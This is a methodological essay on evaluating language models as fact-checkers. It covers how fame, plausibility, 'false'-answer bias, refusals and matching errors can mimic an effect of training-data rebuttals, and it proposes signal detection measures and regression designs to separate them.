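Fully invented claims can't have a published fact-check that matches them exactly. Xu and Yan wrote 100 true and 100 fake news items by hand, and one researcher checked the other's work. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest F1 score, 0.72, and GPT-4o scored 0.58.

One of the fake items stated that Russia had won its war with Ukraine in 2024 and signed a "Kiev Liberation Treaty". Most of the OpenAI models in the test had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and the instructions required them to choose "true" or "false" even if they didn't know. Models with that cutoff could judge the claim only by how plausible it sounded.

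Language models can write invented claims much faster than people, but the claims may not be false. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, asked four models to write misleading stories about recent events. GPT-4o mini then kept the ones that seemed believable and likely to spread. Other models rated how credible the stories were on a seven-point scale, along with genuine information on the same topics. The researchers ran a similar test with 490 archived false claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org and 466 news items from the Associated Press and NPR. These are the differences between the average ratings for genuine and supposedly false material:

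| Model | Archived claims | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.09 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not tested | 0.62 |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that models recognize falsehoods only after fact-checkers have debunked them. Two people examined 150 of the generated stories and classified 114 as true, 28 as impossible to verify, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false.

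A model that gave most of these stories a high rating was therefore often right. Even a perfect judge's ratings would have shown only a small gap between these stories and genuine information. The result doesn't show that models fail on unchecked falsehoods, because the sample contained no confirmed falsehoods.

The selection process probably contributed to this. Believable stories about real events are often believable because they are accurate, and the generating models tended to write cautious, vague reports despite their instructions. Kanaan and colleagues audited the stories and explain the problem, but a reader who saw only the two sets of ratings could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

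They also suggest that recognition explains part of the larger gap on archived claims, since the models may have seen those claims or their rebuttals in training. They removed claims containing obvious clues, such as quotations, phrases like "Says X claims", or the names of American politicians, and the gaps hardly changed. The models are therefore unlikely to have relied on those clues alone, but they could still recognize a familiar rumour without them.

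The generated stories also differed from the falsehoods that fact-checkers usually see, because many read like official announcements. Of the English-language claims that fact-checkers examined in 2024, only 0.5% were claims that an official body had announced something, while 14.9% were claims that a photo or video showed a particular event. Researchers who invent claims could copy common forms, such as claims about photos or videos, and fill in new details.

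For another part of their study, Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 deliberately false notices from fictional organizations and paired each with a legitimate one. This ensures that the correct verdict is known, but some of the notices concern changed schedules or locations that a model has no way to check. An invented claim tests judgment only if the model can know or find a fact that contradicts it.

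## Separating the effect of rebuttals from fame and other causes

Researchers can use private checks and official data to establish whether claims without published fact-checks are true. But comparing a model's accuracy on these claims with its accuracy on rebutted ones does not isolate the effect of rebuttals, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Heavily rebutted claims are usually famous, and some are absurd, so a model could judge them more accurately without having learned any fact-checks.

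### How fame can imitate an effect of rebuttals

Take an invented set of 200 false claims, half of them famous and half obscure. Most of the famous ones have a rebuttal, and most of the obscure ones don't. A model gets these results:

| | With a rebuttal | Without a rebuttal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous claims | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 17 of 20 right (85%) | 5 points |
| Obscure claims | 13 of 20 right (65%) | 48 of 80 right (60%) | 5 points |
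| All claims | 85 of 100 right (85%) | 65 of 100 right (65%) | 20 points |

Overall, the model is 20 points more accurate on rebutted claims than on unrebutted ones, but the gap is only five points among famous claims and five among obscure ones. The other 15 points come from fame, because the model does 25 points better on famous claims, which make up 80% of the rebutted group and 20% of the unrebutted group.

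Even the remaining five points may not be an effect of rebuttals. The famous half includes everything from a story that lasted a week to the claim about Obama's birthplace, and the rebutted claims in it could be the more famous ones.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that background knowledge of a subject helps a model tell true claims from false ones even when its training data can't have included a rebuttal. They had GPT-4o generate 240 false claims about events after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ends, and collected 40 true claims about the same events. GPT-4o-mini then rated how believable each claim was on a seven-point scale while simulating various American adults. It rated the true claims 1.27 points higher than the false claims on which it reported having relevant general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than those on which it reported no factual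 basis.

This evidence is only suggestive because the grouping relies on the model's self-reported knowledge. A model may report relevant knowledge more readily when a claim already seems implausible.

Accuracy and rebuttal counts can also rise together because some claims are implausible. Several organizations may debunk a rumour that a dead president is endorsing a candidate, because it is easy to disprove and people are sharing it. A model can reject the rumour because it is implausible.

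However, some claims attract many fact-checks because they are hard to judge. A politician may repeat a misleading statistic for years because it contains a real figure and sounds right. If models often get such claims wrong despite ten rebuttals, a comparison that ignores difficulty will understate the benefit of those rebuttals. The raw gap in accuracy could therefore be smaller or larger than the true effect of rebuttals.

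### Always answering "false"

In the ClaimReview records that Guo and colleagues analysed, 76.3% of verdicts are "false" and 4.3% are "true". A model that answered "false" to every claim, regardless of its content, would therefore be right on about 95% (76.3 / 80.6) of the claims with a clear verdict. A model with 93% accuracy on those claims would score below that baseline.

Researchers therefore have to report accuracy on true claims too, especially when they test heavily rebutted claims, nearly all of which are false.

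Accuracy combines sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of claim apart (such as true and false), with bias, the tendency to give one answer rather than the other. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately, using the criterion as its measure of bias. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies it to language models, and *GeoContext* (2026) uses it to test whether models wrongly confirm claims about locations.

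For fact-checking, let *H* be the share of false claims that a model calls false, and *F* the share of true claims that it calls false. Then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the model doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. A negative criterion means it leans towards answering "false".

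These two imaginary models are equally good at telling claims apart:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims called false | 90% | 97% |
| True claims called false | 30% | 53% |
| Sensitivity | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Criterion | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Accuracy when 95% of claims are false | 89% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy when half are false | 80% | 72% |

Model B scores higher on a typical fact-check archive only because it labels more claims false. If rebuttals in the training data turned a model like A into a model like B, its accuracy on rebutted claims would rise by seven points, but it would be no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

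The formulas assume that the model's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for true and false claims, which may not hold. If the model rates claims on a scale, researchers can instead calculate the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Random ratings would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini reached about 68% in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

Some models tend to answer "false". *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) tested models on financial claims and found that every model did much worse on true statements than on false ones, with a generally larger bias in smaller models. Prompts can also shift answers. When Laubrock told models what share of texts were AI-written, most of those with chatbot-style training changed their answers by more than the information justified. A prompt that tells a model most claims are false might have a similar effect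 on fact-checking.

A model's bias may also vary by subject. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tests for this by comparing how often four models mislabel real entertainment articles and real hard news as fake. A test of rebuttals likewise needs true claims about the same subjects as the rebutted ones. The Kenya claim could be paired with "Obama was born in Honolulu", and other famous claims with their corrected versions. If a model gets better at rejecting heavily rebutted claims but worse at accepting their true counterparts, it has probably learned to reject claims about the subject whether or not they are true.

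### Adjusting for several features at once

Sorting claims into famous and obscure works when fame is the only other difference. Once a researcher also sorts them by topic, age and wording, most groups contain too few claims to compare. Logistic regression handles this by estimating how each feature changes the odds of a correct answer while holding the other measured features fixed. A suitable version would be:

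log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log(1 + *R*) + popularity + verdict + topic + age + wording + model + claim

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *R* is the number of rebuttals published before the model's cutoff, and *a* sets the starting level. The number to estimate is *b*. If *b* is zero, rebuttals make no difference when the other features are the same.

Adding 1 to *R* lets the formula include claims with no rebuttals, since zero has no logarithm. The logarithm also makes each extra rebuttal count for less than the one before. Suppose accuracy is 70% on claims with no rebuttals and *b* is 0.26. Accuracy would then be about 74% with one rebuttal, 79% with five and 85% with thirty.

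Popularity is the most important of the other terms and the hardest to measure. Wikipedia page views are a reasonable start. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probabilities 22 models assigned to the names of people and things, and found an average correlation of 0.70. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a strong correlation between popularity on Wikipedia and the number of mentions in OLMo's training data. But it found that outside measures of popularity become unreliable for obscure subjects, and most unchecked claims would be about such subjects.

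Page views also measure the fame of a person, not of a claim. Obama's page gets the same number of views whether the claim concerns his birthplace or a forgotten remark about farm subsidies. The regression should therefore include the number of news reports or posts about the claim itself. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) shows one way to handle such overlapping measures. It uses partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for others, to relate each of three kinds of popularity to accuracy.

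When training data is open, search tools such as *Infini-gram mini* (2025) can count exact phrases across web-scale collections. When its developers used it to look for leaked test questions, only 1% to 3% of the flagged items were superficial matches. However, exact searches miss reworded copies.

Where possible, researchers should measure popularity as it was before the first fact-check. Fact-checks themselves generate news reports and page views, so adjusting for later attention would remove part of the effect researchers want to estimate.

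Controlling for **verdict** allows accuracy to differ between true, false and partly true claims. True claims have a rebuttal count of zero unless a fact-checker made a mistake, so the estimate of *b* comes almost entirely from false and misleading claims. A researcher could test whether rebuttals only make a model say "false" more often by giving each true claim the rebuttal count of the false claim it is paired with, then estimating *b* separately for true and false claims. A positive *b* for false claims and a negative *b* for the paired true claims would suggest a bias toward answering "false".

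Topic matters because some subjects are harder and fact-checkers cover some subjects more than others. Age matters because an old claim has had more time to collect rebuttals and ordinary news coverage.

**Wording** includes a claim's length, whether it contains names or numbers, and whether it sounds like a fact or an opinion. It should also include clues to the verdict, such as "a fake video" or "a manipulated image", which some ClaimReview records use to describe a claim. He and colleagues filtered out such records because the text reveals the verdict.

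The **model** variable accounts for some models being more accurate than others. Fame may also affect models differently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided people and things into three levels of popularity and tested models on facts about them. From the least to the most popular level, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of known facts it produced) rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) fell from 69% to 62%. Both measures rose for DeepSeek V3.2, and neither changed much for Llama 4 Scout. A regression that assumes fame helps every model equally could therefore be wrong, so researchers should allow the effects of fame and rebuttals to vary by model.

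The **claim** term groups repeated answers about the same claim, because those answers aren't independent. Without it, the regression would make *b* look far more certain than it is.

### Testing for a jump at the first fact-check

The formula above assumes a gradual rise. To test for a jump, a researcher can add another term, *j*, which applies only to claims with at least one rebuttal. These are the results that different values would produce, starting again from 70%:

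| Pattern | *j* | *b* | One rebuttal | Five | Thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 0.89 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Gradual rise only | 0 | 0.26 | 74% | 79% | 85% |
| Jump, then a gradual rise | 0.45 | 0.13 | 80% | 82% | 85% |

A researcher should pick similar numbers of claims with no rebuttals, one, a few and many, even if this means searching hard for the last group. Most claims have just one fact-check, so a random sample from an archive would provide little data for estimating how accuracy changes between one and thirty.

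Repeating the analysis on rebutted claims alone also helps. If accuracy still rises with the number of rebuttals, differences between the claims fact-checkers chose and those they ignored can't explain the rise. Fame still could, because more organizations may have chosen to rebut the more famous claims.

### Which features go with errors

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* is the closest large analysis to this regression. It doesn't count rebuttals, but it shows how strongly accuracy varies with other features. Saju, Bleier and colleagues tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims from 2007 to 2024 in 30 languages, and ran a logistic regression only on GPT-3.5's answers.

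An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature goes with more correct answers. The last column shows what each ratio would do to an accuracy of 60%:

| Feature of the claim | Odds ratio | 60% would become |
|---|---|---|
| One year more recent | 1.098 | 62% |
| Worded as opinion instead of fact | 2.70 | 80% |
| Rated partly true or misleading instead of false | 0.50 | 43% |
| In Arabic instead of English | 0.43 | 39% |
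| In Polish instead of English | 0.58 | 47% |

Before adjustment for other features, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment, but only 21.9% about health and pandemics. The claim about the road budget would fall into two difficult categories because it is a statement of fact and concerns public spending.

These differences are large enough to hide or imitate a moderate effect of rebuttals, and rebuttals may have caused part of them. Fact-checkers in many countries debunked the same coronavirus rumours, so heavy coverage could be part of why the model did well on health. The regression can't show this without a measure of coverage.

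The gap between facts and opinions may partly reflect how plausible the claims sound. GPT-3.5 assigned the labels, and it labelled 60% of the claims as opinions, which is odd because fact-checkers chose claims they could check. One of these was a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory. The researchers read 50 of the labels and accepted 48, but the opinion category still seems to include some factual claims that merely sound argumentative or far-fetched.

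Claims up to 2020 came from an existing test set and later ones from Google's ClaimReview feed. This change of source may also explain some of the advantage for recent claims.

### How refusals change a score

The models in this study could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.31%, but gave no verdict on 43.02% of the claims. It can't have been right about 73% of all the claims if it answered only 57% of them, so the accuracy figure must cover just the claims it answered. If the researchers scored every model this way, the ranking changes when refusals count as failures:

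| Model | Accuracy on answered claims | No verdict | Right, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 43.0% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.4% | 16.6% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% | 34% |

GPT-4o falls from first place to third. Neither ranking is simply correct, because a refusal is better than a wrong answer but less useful than a right one.

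The same issue affects GPT-4o's score of 83.5% on claims about events after its cutoff. It gave a verdict on only 917 of those claims, so it was right on roughly 39% of all 1,970.

The way a study counts refusals could change its comparison of rebutted and unrebutted claims. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 rebutted claims and gets 85 right, but answers only 50 of 100 unrebutted claims and gets 45 right. Its accuracy on the claims it answered is about 90% in both groups, so rebuttals seem to make no difference. But its accuracy on all claims, including those it refused to answer, is 85% for rebutted claims and 45% for unrebutted ones.

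This model may have learned when to give a verdict, or it may have answered only the easiest unrebutted claims. A study should report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each group. It can also run one regression on whether the model gives a verdict and another on whether its verdicts are right. Most of the gap between the 93% and 76% rejection rates for state-made stories came from unclear answers, so the size of that gap depends heavily on how unclear answers are scored.

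### Fact-checks published after the cutoff

No list of features will capture everything that makes a claim famous or easy. Fact-checks published after a model's training cutoff provide another test because the model can't have learned them in training, although they often cover the same kinds of claims as earlier ones.

The researcher separately counts the rebuttals published before and after the training cutoff and includes both counts in the regression. If the later count predicts accuracy about as well as the earlier one, the counts probably reflect how famous a claim is or how easy it is to judge. If only the earlier count predicts accuracy, it becomes more likely that training on rebuttals affects accuracy.

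Suppose two equally prominent false claims about Governor Lane circulate in May 2024. Three organizations rebut the first in June, and three others rebut the second in July. A model whose training data ends on June 30 could have learned only the first set of rebuttals. If models are just as accurate on the second claim across many such pairs, the fact-checks probably don't explain their accuracy on the first.

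This control can fail in several ways:

- **The model reads the later fact-checks.** This can happen if web search is on or if the training data extends past the stated cutoff. OpenAI has documented the use of some newer data, according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*.
- **The search misses earlier rebuttals.** A rumour with five fact-checks after the cutoff may have had others before it. The later count would then predict accuracy because of rebuttals that the model did learn, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the result to fame.
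- **The claim becomes famous only after the cutoff.** Its later fact-checks then reflect attention that was missing from the training data. The later count could fail to predict accuracy even if fame before the cutoff explains everything.

The last problem is the most serious, because it could make the effect of fame look like an effect of rebuttals. Researchers can reduce it by using only claims that were already circulating before the cutoff and measuring their popularity at that time. This leaves few claims, since organizations that check the same claim usually do so within days of each other.

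Comparing all claims from before a model's cutoff with all later claims doesn't isolate the effect of rebuttals, because the claims themselves also change. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66% on claims before its cutoff to nearly 80% on later ones, and GPT-4o's rose from 73% to 80%. Missing rebuttals can't explain an improvement, so changes in the claims, the refusals or some other factor must have outweighed any effect of missing rebuttals.

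Using models with different training cutoffs makes the control stronger, because the fact-check count for the same claim then differs between models. Giving each claim its own intercept in the regression removes the effect of any fixed feature of the claim that affects all the models equally, including its plausibility. The regression still has to account for ordinary news published between the cutoffs.

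### How errors in the count affect the estimate

All of these methods depend on counts that contain matching errors. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller, because they put some claims in the wrong group.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on rebutted claims and 75% on unrebutted ones. The researcher's search misses rebuttals for 20% of the claims in the "unrebutted" group, and 10% of those in the "rebutted" group have only false matches. The measured accuracy would then be:

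- "rebutted" group: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 75% = 84%
- "unrebutted" group: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 85% = 77%

The gap shrinks from ten points to seven. With counts instead of two groups, random errors reduce the estimated slope by approximately this factor:

*V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of the true values of log(1 + *R*) across claims, and *E* is the variance of the errors in log(1 + *R*). If *E* is half of *V*, the factor is two-thirds, so a true *b* of 0.26 would appear as about 0.17.

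Adjusting for popularity makes this worse. If popularity accounts for half the variation in the true counts, only the other half remains for estimating *b*, while the errors stay just as large. The factor falls to one-half, and the estimate of *b* is 0.13. The estimated effect of popularity may wrongly include some of the missing effect.

Matching errors can also make a jump in accuracy look like a gradual rise. Suppose accuracy is 70% for claims with no rebuttals and 85% for claims with one or more. If one in five claims recorded with no rebuttals actually has one, and one in five recorded with a single rebuttal has none, the measured accuracies will be 73% and 82%. Claims recorded with ten rebuttals almost certainly have at least one, so their accuracy stays at 85%, and accuracy appears to climb gradually with the number of rebuttals.

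Errors can also inflate the estimate. A loose matching threshold may wrongly merge more records for famous people because there are more similar claims about them. The count would then partly measure fame, which could make the effect of rebuttals look larger. An imperfect measure of popularity can have the same result, because *b* absorbs some of the fame that the measure misses.

A researcher can check for these problems by reading a random sample of the matches, searching by hand for missed rebuttals, and repeating the regression with strict and loose matching thresholds. If *b* grows as the matching becomes more accurate, the errors probably made a real effect look smaller. If *b* shrinks, the errors may have made the count partly a measure of fame.
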